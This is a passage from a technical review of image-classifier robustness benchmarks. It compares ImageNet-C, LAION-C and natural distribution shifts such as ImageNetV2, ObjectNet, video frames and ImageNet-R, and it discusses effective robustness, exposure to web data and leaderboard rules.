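| Pixel (uneven pixelation) | 0.3 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
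| Gabor (patterned noise) | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 1.6 | 13.9 | 10.0 |
| Mean without JPEG | 1.8 | 10.2 | 10.4 |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend $L_2$ training as the stronger baseline, but without the JPEG attack the two methods are practically tied in this comparison. On CIFAR-10, $L_2$ training led by 45.8% to 41.5% with the ordinary training set, but the two were level when the researchers added a large set of generated images. The recommendation may still be right, but the average alone makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is.

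A useful report would list every corruption and recalculate the mean with each family removed in turn. If removing one family changes which of two methods scores better, the benchmark can't support a general claim that either is better.

### Four ways to build the test

A fixed new set such as ImageNet-C-bar is the easiest option for its users, because anyone can score a finished network on it and compare results directly. But researchers can come to tune to it, and it then needs to be replaced. Mintun and colleagues suggest using their selection procedure to generate another dissimilar set when checking a particular system, which would at least prevent tuning to a published list.

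Leave-one-family-out tests make better use of a small collection of corruptions. Researchers train a network on all families but one, test it on the missing family, and repeat this for each family. The experiments by Geirhos, Mu and Yin and their colleagues came close to this design, but they left out one type of corruption at a time instead of a whole family. The design requires one full training run per family. It also works only when researchers can divide the training data into families, so it would be hard to apply to AugMix, whose blended copies can resemble blur even though there is no blur operation to remove. Finally, it doesn't directly test the network that people will eventually use, which would normally be trained on all the families.

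Procedural generation replaces a fixed list of corruptions with a program that draws new settings for every test, such as the position and size of each snowflake. This provides an unlimited supply of corruptions and prevents networks from memorising particular patterns. But a thousand draws from one noise generator are still roughly one type of corruption, so the number of different generators matters more than the number of draws. A training method that uses similar random operations could also expose the network to much of what the test contains.

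The protocol of Kaufmann and colleagues goes a step further and searches for the most harmful settings. For an attack $A$ with settings $\delta$ and strength limit $\varepsilon_A$, it estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_{A}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon_A}\mathbf{1}\{f(A(x,\delta))=y\}\Big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the classifier $f$ gives the right label and 0 otherwise. A picture counts as correct only if the search finds no settings that fool the classifier. ImageNet-C instead draws random settings and averages the results.

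That difference has a large effect on the scores. DeepAugment with AugMix, which does very well on ImageNet-C, classified only 1.8% of ImageNet-UA pictures correctly, compared with 1.6% for the standard network. When Kaufmann and colleagues left out the search, models' scores correlated with their scores on ImageNet-C. With the search, the results looked more like those for ordinary adversarial attacks. The low score is not evidence that DeepAugment with AugMix overfitted to ImageNet-C, because the test changes both the types of corruption and the way their settings are chosen. Augmentation can still help in this setting. On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix to one version of adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 37.3% to 45.1%.

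Random settings are the more natural choice for corruptions caused by cameras and weather, which aren't chosen to exploit a classifier's weaknesses. Separating tuning attacks from test attacks is useful whether the settings are random or found by a search for those weaknesses. However, Kaufmann and colleagues chose the eight test attacks for their variety and effectiveness, not for their distance from existing benchmarks, and ImageNet-C's corruptions inspired three of them (JPEG, pixel and snow). A corruption test modelled on their protocol would also need to check that its test corruptions differ enough from those in existing benchmarks.

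### Rules for a leaderboard

Public rankings need rules about training because they compare networks from many teams. *RobustBench* (2020) proposed leaderboards for two kinds of adversarial attack and for common corruptions. It restricts the types of model that may enter because some defences make standard attacks fail without making the classifier more robust. It plans to relax these restrictions when reliable tests for the excluded types exist.

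Overfitting to corruptions depends on the training images and on how researchers chose the settings, so restricting the type of model doesn't address it. A ban on the exact test corruptions would still allow close substitutes, so entrants would need to disclose every image operation used in training and every corruption whose scores they had seen during development. The organisers could then measure how closely the training images resemble the test corruptions and publish the result beside the score. They could also keep one family of corruptions private and change it from time to time, so that no team could tune to it.

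## Are any corruptions still unseen by models trained on web images?

A corruption is held out only if it is missing from the training data. Researchers can check this fairly well for ImageNet, but hardly at all for billions of pictures collected from the web. Such collections almost certainly contain every kind of corruption in ImageNet-C, though some artificial distortions are probably still new to the networks trained on them. No experiment has yet measured how much of these networks' robustness to corruptions comes from having seen similar ones in training.

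### What web collections contain

The best-known network of this type is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It learns to match pictures with their captions, and can then classify a photograph by choosing the category name that fits it best. Open versions of CLIP train on datasets published by the organisation LAION. LAION-400M has about 400 million captioned pictures, and LAION-5B has 5.85 billion.

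Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and pixelated pictures. They did not count these pictures, so nobody knows how common each corruption is, but a corruption may not need to be common for models to learn to handle it. In Mintun and colleagues' experiments on small images, networks handled impulse noise well until its share of the training pictures was almost zero. If only one picture in 100,000 had a given corruption, LAION-400M would still contain 4,000 examples of it.

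Severe corruptions may be rarer than mild ones. LAION used CLIP to filter out pictures that didn't match their captions. A picture too damaged for CLIP to recognise would probably have been removed, unless the caption mentioned the damage.

### Exposure has not solved ImageNet-C

Training on web images does not seem to be enough to make ImageNet-C easy. In *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026), OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, a large open version of CLIP, averages 62.5% accuracy at severity 3, compared with 57.6% for a network pretrained on clean ImageNet photographs. OpenCLIP leads by 16 points on defocus blur and about 9 on fog, contrast and snow, but by only 4 on JPEG compression and 2 on Gaussian noise. It is slightly behind on pixelation and motion blur.

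This pattern doesn't fit a simple explanation based on exposure, because compression must be among the most common flaws in web pictures. But ImageNet's photographs also came from the web, so the network trained on ImageNet had seen some compression too. The two networks differ in more than their data, so the comparison is rough.

*Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an ordinary CLIP network averages only 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C, and 13.0% on Gaussian noise. In contrast, *SwordBench* left out the highest severity and found that only Gaussian and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across several networks. ImageNet-C may therefore be close to saturated for some networks at mild severities, but it isn't for CLIP in general.

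### Evidence from sketches and paintings

The best experiments on exposure concern artistic styles. CLIP is much better than ImageNet networks at recognising sketches, but LAION-400M contains many sketches. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 3.1% of the black-and-white sketches in the ImageNet-Sketch test set, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches without a close match to 69% on duplicated ones.

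To test whether the similar pictures caused the high accuracy, they removed them and trained CLIP again. For a test picture $t$ and a training set $D$, they defined the nearest-neighbour similarity as

$$s_t(D)=\max_{x\in D}s(t,x),$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between two pictures' features in a CLIP network. They then deleted every web picture that was closer to some test sketch than any ImageNet training picture was. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million pictures and left a collection no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

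Removing the most similar pictures lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to reach about 14%, so CLIP lost only about 15% of its advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similarity contributes to CLIP's performance on unusual pictures but is not the main cause.

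Some of the same researchers challenge that conclusion in a follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They point out that deleting the closest matches leaves other sketches and paintings in the data. A sketch of a cat can still teach a network how sketches look, even if the test shows a dog. At least 6.4% of the images left after the first experiment's most thorough deletion were renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and similar images.

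They therefore trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions and built a set of 57 million pictures, almost all photographs. The table compares CLIP networks trained on this set and on two others of the same size. Accuracies are averages over several test sets.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
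| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random selection from the web collection | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut CLIP's accuracy on them by almost half but hardly changed its accuracy on photographs. This is strong evidence that CLIP needs training examples in a style to do well on it, but not close copies of the test pictures. The result is compatible with the first experiment, which removed only near matches rather than the whole style.

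Neither experiment's main test sets include corruptions. The direct equivalent would be to train CLIP on web pictures without any noise, blur or compression, but this would be hard to do. Blur varies continuously, so any cutoff for excluding photographs would be arbitrary, and nearly all photographs on the web are compressed. Removing a single, more distinctive corruption, such as strong pixel noise, would be more practical. The results on styles suggest that exposure matters for corruptions too, but they can't show how much.

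### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues took the opposite approach and left the training data alone, designing distortions that even a web collection should not contain. Their benchmark, LAION-C, applies six of them at five severities:

| Distortion | Effect | Mildest to strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a patch of another photograph of similar colour | Tile size 4 to 28 |
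| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, slanted line segments | 224 to 60 columns of lines |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and misaligns the colours | 4 to 20 blocks |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares | Brightness changes of 50 to as much as 255 |
| Geometric shapes | Scatters circles, stars and squares over the picture | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Scatters small patches of other photographs over the picture | 100 to 1,200 patches |

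LAION-C contains 131,040 distorted pictures made from 4,368 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, sorted into sixteen broad categories such as dog, boat and chair. Li and colleagues set the strongest level of distortion so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer could only guess. Unlike a normal corruption benchmark, LAION-C therefore includes pictures in which the object is no longer recognisable. At the strongest level, stickers cover 92% of the object on average, and shapes cover 93%.

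The LAION-C evaluation covered 58 networks, from older ones trained only on ImageNet to large ones pretrained on web data. For 40 networks with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between ImageNet-C and LAION-C (Kendall's tau) was 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means the two benchmarks put about 83% of pairs of networks in the same order. ImageNet-C is therefore still a fair guide to which of two networks will do better on LAION-C, even if its corruptions are no longer new.

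### People against networks

Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that people did better than networks on most distortions. Li and colleagues ran a similar test with nineteen people, who classified 600 pictures each. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and participants then had two seconds to choose one of sixteen icons. The practice rounds used different distortions so that participants couldn't get used to the test distortions in advance.

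The table shows percent accuracy averaged over the five severities. The last column gives the highest score on each distortion among the sixteen image classifiers for which Li and colleagues list full results.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
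| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The best network beats the best person on four of the six distortions and is about level on a fifth. EVA-G, the strongest single network, averages 67.5% over all six, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 19.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

The differences in the first three comparisons could be due to chance. Each person worked on only two distortions, so about six people attempted each one, with 300 pictures per person. A score near 50% from 300 pictures has a standard error of almost three points. The leads on the other three distortions, of 18 to 41 points, are far too large to be due to chance.

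Networks may reach these scores in a different way from people. Li and colleagues measured whether the two failed on the same pictures, using error consistency:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. The result is 1 when both err on exactly the same pictures and 0 when their errors are unrelated. The values were at most about 0.45. When stickers cover nearly the whole object, a network can still guess the category from the remaining background, such as water around a boat. This is useful, but it differs from recognising the object through the distortion.

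Some of the success may also come from training that resembles the test, even when the distortion itself is absent from the training pictures. EVA and BEiT, two families of network, are pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, and stickers also hide parts of images. The four networks from these families score 35 to 53% on stickers, while none of the other twelve classifiers exceeds 25%. Li and colleagues suggest this kind of pretraining as one possible reason for good results on covered pictures. It can't be the whole explanation, because the two BEiT networks score only about 12% on geometric shapes, while the two EVA networks score 76 and 81%.

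### Can networks learn the distortions?

Low scores on LAION-C could mean that the distortions destroy the information needed to classify the pictures. Li and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning a very large vision transformer, pretrained on web data, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same six distortions. The last two columns give its accuracy at the highest severity.

| Distortion | Before | After | Before, highest severity | After, highest severity |
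|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 47.1% | 93.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 56.6% | 92.5% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | – | – |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | – | – |

The dashes mark two distortions for which the published results by severity do not match the published averages.

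Most of the information is clearly still in the distorted images. Learning the distortions lowered the network's accuracy on clean images only from 99.8% to 99.2%. Li and colleagues present the experiment as a test of what can be learned and ask others not to train on LAION-C, because its value depends on its distortions being unfamiliar to models. They also suspect that the fine-tuned network relies partly on cues that people would not use.

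The same experiment on ImageNet-C would test the exposure claim directly. If web-trained networks have already learned to handle blur and noise, fine-tuning on these corruptions should improve them only slightly. A gain as large as the one on vertical lines would mean occasional exposure to a corruption in web images has a very different effect from fine-tuning on it.

### Is LAION-C further from web data?

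Besides the search for examples, Li and colleagues give two arguments that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained networks than ImageNet-C. One uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of the difference between two collections of images. A network turns every image into a list of features, and the FID compares the mean and the spread of the features in the two collections. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the mean vectors and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ the covariance matrices, then

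$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big).$$

With a single feature, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between two image sets is the squared difference between the feature's means plus the squared difference between its standard deviations. Li and colleagues found an FID of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

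The difference is in the expected direction, but the FID can't show that a distortion is missing from the training data, because rare pictures hardly affect it. Suppose each picture has one feature, which is 0 for every picture in a large training set and 100 for every test picture. The FID is then 10,000. If the feature changes to 100 in one of every 10,000 training pictures, the FID falls only to 9,999, but the distance from each test picture to the nearest training picture falls from 100 to 0. Mintun and colleagues' results suggest that this nearest distance matters more for robustness, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues had already calculated a similar quantity for LAION.

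Li and colleagues also don't give an FID between LAION and clean ImageNet photographs. Part of the 40 must come from the difference in subject matter between the two collections, so the ratio of 70 to 40 has no clear meaning.

Another problem is that the FID is computed from the features of a CLIP network, which also learned from web images. If CLIP has become robust to blur, a blurred photograph will have nearly the same features as a sharp one, and the FID will be low regardless of how common blur is in the data. The FID therefore partly measures how much a distortion changes CLIP's features, which is close to measuring CLIP's robustness.

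Li and colleagues' other argument, that difficulty is a sign of novelty, has the same weakness. They reason that if the same networks do much worse on one benchmark than on another, the harder benchmark is probably further from the networks' training data. But a picture can also be hard because little of the object is still visible, and Li and colleagues chose the distortions partly because networks found them hard.

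The paper's fine-tuning results help separate difficulty due to lack of training from difficulty due to lost information. On vertical lines at the highest severity, training raised accuracy from 19% to 90%, so nearly all of the difficulty came from lack of training. On the strongest mosaics, accuracy reached only 48% after training, so much of the difficulty probably comes from lost information. The luminance checkerboard is as artificial as the others, yet the network scored 88% on it before any fine-tuning. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a distortion is new to a network.

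Some of the six corruptions may not be new to models trained on web images. The glitch effect is based on a public program that makes such images, and photo mosaics are a familiar kind of poster. Li and colleagues searched LAION for ImageNet-C's corruptions but don't describe a similar search for their own. Vertical lines are more likely to be unseen, because the effect is unusual and fine-tuning improved accuracy on it so much.

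### The case for artificial distortions

Li and colleagues argue that web collections probably contain every realistic corruption already, so testing a network on something truly unfamiliar requires artificial distortions, even extreme ones. LAION-C might seem irrelevant in practice, since no ordinary camera produces mosaics or scatters stars over a photograph, but they intend its six distortions as stand-ins for unforeseen problems that could arise when a network is in use.

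The distortions were also chosen to test particular abilities. Mosaics and stickers add misleading details, so a network has to use the picture as a whole. Vertical lines and glitches destroy texture. Geometric shapes require recognising a partly hidden object, and the checkerboard requires adjusting to local changes in brightness. People have all these abilities to some degree, so it is reasonable to expect them of a robust network.

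The argument is sound for studying generalisation, since a good score on vertical lines is hard to explain by exposure during training, but it is weaker for choosing a network for a particular job. If web data does cover all realistic corruptions, a network that handles fog because it was trained on foggy images is just as useful as one that generalises to fog without such training. LAION-C would then matter mainly for rare failures that the web data didn't cover, and nobody has shown that LAION-C scores predict performance in those cases.

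### Newer models

Li and colleagues also used 48,000 of the pictures to test two general-purpose models that accept images. GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both higher than the average person's score. The models date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times. No LAION-C results appear to have been published for the multimodal models of 2026.

In *Back to Source*, Yang, Chen and Huang (2026) use LAION-C to compare ways of adapting a vision transformer at test time. They test on ImageNet-C at severity 5 but on LAION-C only at severity 3, because its distortions are so difficult.

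Tests of newer multimodal models measure different things from LAION-C. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) still adapts ImageNet-C's style of corruption. *BRUCE* (2026) includes Gemini 3.5 Flash and tests answers to scientific questions about damaged images, so a wrong answer may reflect poor knowledge of chemistry as much as poor vision. *DistortBench* (2026) asks models to name the distortion in an image. They can identify strong Gaussian blur but often fail to identify jitter. These results can't replace a LAION-C score because naming a distortion is a different skill from recognising the object in a distorted image.

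LAION-C has been public since 2025, so the web data used to train newer models could include its images or others made with its published methods. A test of current models would also have to consider this.

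## Does robustness to synthetic corruptions predict robustness to natural dataset shifts?

ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and LAION-C all edit existing photographs. In practice, images often differ from the training data without any editing, because other people collected them, in other places or by other rules. This is called a natural dataset shift. Robustness to synthetic corruptions predicts robustness to some of these shifts but not others. Methods that do well on ImageNet-C also improve recognition of paintings and toys, and some improve recognition of video frames, but they barely improve recognition of new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet. Published correlations range from about zero to above 0.8, largely because researchers measured robustness in different ways.

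### Effective and relative robustness

A network that is better at classifying ordinary photographs will usually be better at classifying unusual ones too. Its higher score on a shifted test set may therefore have nothing to do with robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed two measures that deal with this problem. Write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for the accuracy of network $f$ on the ordinary test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on the shifted one. Its effective robustness is

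$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard network with ordinary accuracy $x$. To find $\beta$, they took networks trained on ImageNet without any robustness method and fitted a straight line to their two accuracies, after converting each accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A network above the line has positive effective robustness.

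The following example uses two networks that Taori and colleagues describe, with invented values for the baseline:

| | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80% | 75% | 68% | +7 points |
| Network B | 90% | 76% | 80% | -4 points |

B is slightly more accurate than A on the shifted images, but a standard network that matches B on ordinary images would be more accurate than B on the shifted ones. A is far more accurate on the shifted images than its accuracy on ordinary images predicts.

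High effective robustness doesn't make a network useful, however, because a training method can raise it while lowering both accuracies. The second measure, relative robustness, compares the treated network $f'$ with the network $f$ it came from:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

Suppose A came from a standard network with 90% ordinary accuracy and 80% shifted accuracy. A's relative robustness is then -5 points, so the standard network is the better choice for anyone who cares about accuracy on the shifted images. To be useful, a method needs positive values on both measures.

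Gu and colleagues reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under colour corruptions, but they did not correct for ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues did, and found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.5, although differences in how the two groups prepared the videos may also have contributed to the gap. One network that Taori and colleagues tested had been trained on images with altered colour saturation. It lost 1 point of accuracy when saturation changed, compared with 12 for a standard network, but it lost almost as much as the standard network between neighbouring video frames (18 points compared with 19).

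### 204 networks on unedited images

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. The collection included 78 standard networks, 86 with some robustness method and 30 trained on much more data. The synthetic conditions included 38 versions of common corruptions, some applied in memory and some taken from the released ImageNet-C files. The natural test sets included:

- ImageNetV2, the new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure
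- ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes
- single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust
- ImageNet-A, photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

For standard networks, ordinary accuracy explained almost all of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 ($r^2=1.00$ after rounding) and 95% of it on ObjectNet. The table shows that the methods discussed in earlier sections changed this relationship little. Corruption accuracy is the average over all 38 versions.

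| Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 | -0.77 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | -0.53 |
| Stylized-ImageNet and ordinary photographs | 74.6 | 47.9 | 0.55 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | 0.73 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | -0.08 |
| ResNet-50 trained on four of the test corruptions | 72.7 | 51.8 | 0.05 |
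| ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories | 76.2 | 47.3 | 2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram photographs | 82.7 | 60.8 | 1.59 |
| ResNet-101 pretrained on 300 million Google images | 79.2 | 53.5 | -0.23 |

DeepAugment with AugMix raised corruption accuracy by almost 17 points. On ImageNetV2, it raised effective robustness by 0.7 points and slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. The slope that Recht and colleagues measured implies a net gain of about a third of a point in accuracy on the new photographs. Training on larger and more varied datasets helped more, but not reliably, as the last row shows.

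Among the networks outside the standard group, effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation with effective robustness on ObjectNet was -0.01.

The correlation on ImageNetV2 is low partly because effective robustness varies so little there. Nearly all the networks lie within two points of the line, and five ResNet-50s with ordinary training already differ by about a point, ranging from -0.77 to 0.31. With 10,000 test photographs, sampling error alone is about half a point for a single accuracy. If half of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2 were due to chance, a true correlation of 0.34 would look like 0.24. The practical conclusion would hardly change, though, since even a perfect correlation would only help predict differences of a point or two.

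Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested 40 networks on the same natural shifts but focused more on how well networks adapt to new tasks. According to Taori and colleagues, the two studies reach similar conclusions overall. This agreement helps confirm the conclusions for a separate choice of networks, but it isn't evidence about other kinds of shift, because both studies used the same natural test sets.

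### Some corruptions predict better than the average

The average over many corruptions hides large differences between them. For each corruption, Taori and colleagues calculated the correlation between effective robustness to that corruption and effective robustness on each natural test set. The table gives a selection of these correlations, calculated with the released ImageNet-C files.

| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid frames | YTBB frames |
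|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Saturation | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Defocus blur | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Contrast | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Impulse noise | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

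Robustness to noise was almost unrelated to robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, so a gain on ImageNet-C that comes mainly from the noise corruptions is very weak evidence of greater robustness to these two shifts.

Brightness looks like a much better guide, but it is not a dependable substitute for a natural test set. It is the best of about forty candidates, so it will look better than it is, partly by luck. Its predictive value also changes with the file format. When brightness is applied in memory instead of read from the released files, the correlation falls from 0.56 to 0.34 for ImageNetV2 and from 0.48 to 0.11 for ObjectNet.

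Training on a corruption does not produce robustness to natural shifts, even when robustness to that corruption predicts it. A ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of -0.28 on ImageNetV2, and one trained on saturation changes had -0.27, compared with -0.36 for the standard network trained with the same set-up. The correlation may instead come from a shared cause, such as more varied training data, that helps networks handle both brightness changes and new photographs.

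Training on motion blur shows why relative robustness is also needed. It raised effective robustness on ImageNetV2 to 1.49, more than DeepAugment did, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 76.1% to 67.5%. The same slope as before implies that this network would be about eight points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than the standard one.

### Video frames are an exception

The correlations with the two sets of video frames were much higher, at 0.61 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.52 for YTBB-Robust. Training on corruptions also helped directly on these sets. The table shows the results for ResNet-50s on YTBB-Robust, in points.

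| Training corruption | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Pixelation | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Greyscale | 6.9 | 1.8 |

Taori and colleagues do not establish the cause. Video frames are often more heavily compressed and less sharp than photographs, so they may resemble the training corruptions. The large gain from training on JPEG compression fits this explanation. But the evidence is weaker than for ImageNetV2, because the YTBB set has only 2,530 frames, its categories match ImageNet's poorly, and the line for standard networks fits less well ($r^2=0.83$). The gains also weren't consistent across the other natural shifts.

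A stricter video test uses the worst prediction among up to twenty similar neighbouring frames. On this test, adversarial training raised effective robustness by an average of 6.7 points for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 for YTBB-Robust, but average relative robustness among the ResNet-50s was -8.5 and -0.7 points respectively. The adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy from frame to frame but had much lower accuracy to begin with.

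### Paintings, toys and embroidery

*The Many Faces of Robustness* gives the main opposing evidence. It introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 unedited images of paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. ImageNet's collectors had asked for photographs only, so networks trained on ImageNet have seen few renditions.

The next table compares results on ImageNet-R with mCE on ImageNet-C. All the networks are ResNet-50s except the ResNet-152, and ordinary error covers the same 200 categories as ImageNet-R.

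| Network | mCE on ImageNet-C | Ordinary error (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) | Gain on ImageNet-R (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 7.9 | 63.9 | – |
| Pretraining on 21,000 categories | 65.8 | 7.0 | 62.8 | 1.1 |
| Speckle noise training | 68.3 | 8.1 | 62.1 | 1.8 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 7.1 | 58.9 | 5.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | 6.8 | 58.7 | 5.2 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 69.3 | 8.9 | 58.5 | 5.4 |
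| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 7.5 | 57.8 | 6.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 53.6 | 8.0 | 53.2 | 10.7 |

DeepAugment with AugMix lowered error under the natural shift by 10.7 points but left error on ordinary photographs almost unchanged, so better recognition of them can't explain the gain. Taori and colleagues confirmed this with their own measure, effective robustness, which was 10.2 points for a ResNet-50 trained this way and 11.2 for a larger ResNeXt-101. This is strong evidence that training on artificially altered images can help with a natural shift.

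The evidence that a method's ImageNet-C score predicts its gain on ImageNet-R is weaker. AugMix and pretraining on more categories have almost the same mCE, but AugMix gained nearly five times as much on ImageNet-R. Speckle noise training has a slightly better mCE than Stylized-ImageNet but gained only a third as much. Nearly three quarters of speckle noise training's improvement on ImageNet-C came from the three noise corruptions, and the drawings and toys in ImageNet-R don't resemble noisy photographs. Methods with similar ImageNet-C scores can therefore differ greatly on ImageNet-R, depending on which corruptions they improved on.

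The correlation also depends on which networks are compared. Across all of Taori and colleagues' networks except the standard ones, effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of 0.35 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. The correlation was 0.76 among networks whose robustness method was neither adversarial training nor extra data. Corruption scores would therefore be useful for predicting which augmentation method does better on renditions, but much less useful for comparing an augmentation method with an adversarially trained network.

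The comparison is harder still for networks trained on more data, because their training images may include renditions. Pretraining a ResNeXt-101 on about a billion Instagram images lowered its ImageNet-R error from 57.5% to 24.2%, a far larger improvement than any augmentation produced. Nobody outside Facebook could check how many of those images were paintings or cartoons. The experiments that trained CLIP with and without renditions suggest that exposure to renditions explains a good part of this improvement.

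### Changes of place, year and viewpoint

The same augmentation methods did little to improve robustness to two other natural shifts in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. In the first, StreetView StoreFronts, networks classify shopfronts into twenty types of business. The training images were all taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a newer camera system. Each test set changed only the year, the camera or the country.

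The standard network's error barely changed on images from older cameras or earlier years. It was 27.2% on ordinary test images and 28.6% on those from the old camera, but 56.7% on images from France. AugMix lowered the error on French images by only 1.3 points, and DeepAugment raised it by 2.4. DeepAugment also raised the error on ordinary test images to 30.5%, so it produced a worse classifier for this task. French shopfronts differ from North American ones in architecture and design, and distorting images cannot reproduce those differences.

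The second, DeepFashion Remixed, changes how large clothes appear in the picture, how much of them is visible, the viewpoint and the zoom. The score is mean average precision (higher is better). AugMix raised the average score on the shifted sets from 55.1 to 57.3, but raised the score on ordinary test images more, from 77.6 to 80.4. None of the tested methods improved the score on shifted images by much more than the score on ordinary images would predict. On this shift, the results agree with those of Taori and colleagues.

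The two sides therefore disagree less about the measurements than about what to conclude from them. *The Many Faces of Robustness* presents the ImageNet-R gains as clear evidence against the hypothesis that robustness methods cannot help with natural shifts. The final version of Taori and colleagues' paper makes the milder claim that current methods bring little or no consistent improvement. They accept DeepAugment's large gain on ImageNet-R but found that it gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. These results can both be true if "natural shift" covers several unrelated problems. *The Many Faces of Robustness* reaches a similar conclusion, since no method it tested helped with every shift. The gains it reports did extend to a small set of blurry photographs, but blur is a different kind of shift from a change in how people collected the images.

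*The Many Faces of Robustness* also cites a reason to give ImageNetV2 less weight. Engstrom and colleagues found a statistical bias in how ImageNetV2's photographs were selected, and estimated that correcting for it would reduce the accuracy drop from 11–14 points to 3.6. If they are right, the shift in ImageNetV2 is too small for any method to show a large gain on it.

### Would a better mix of corruptions help?

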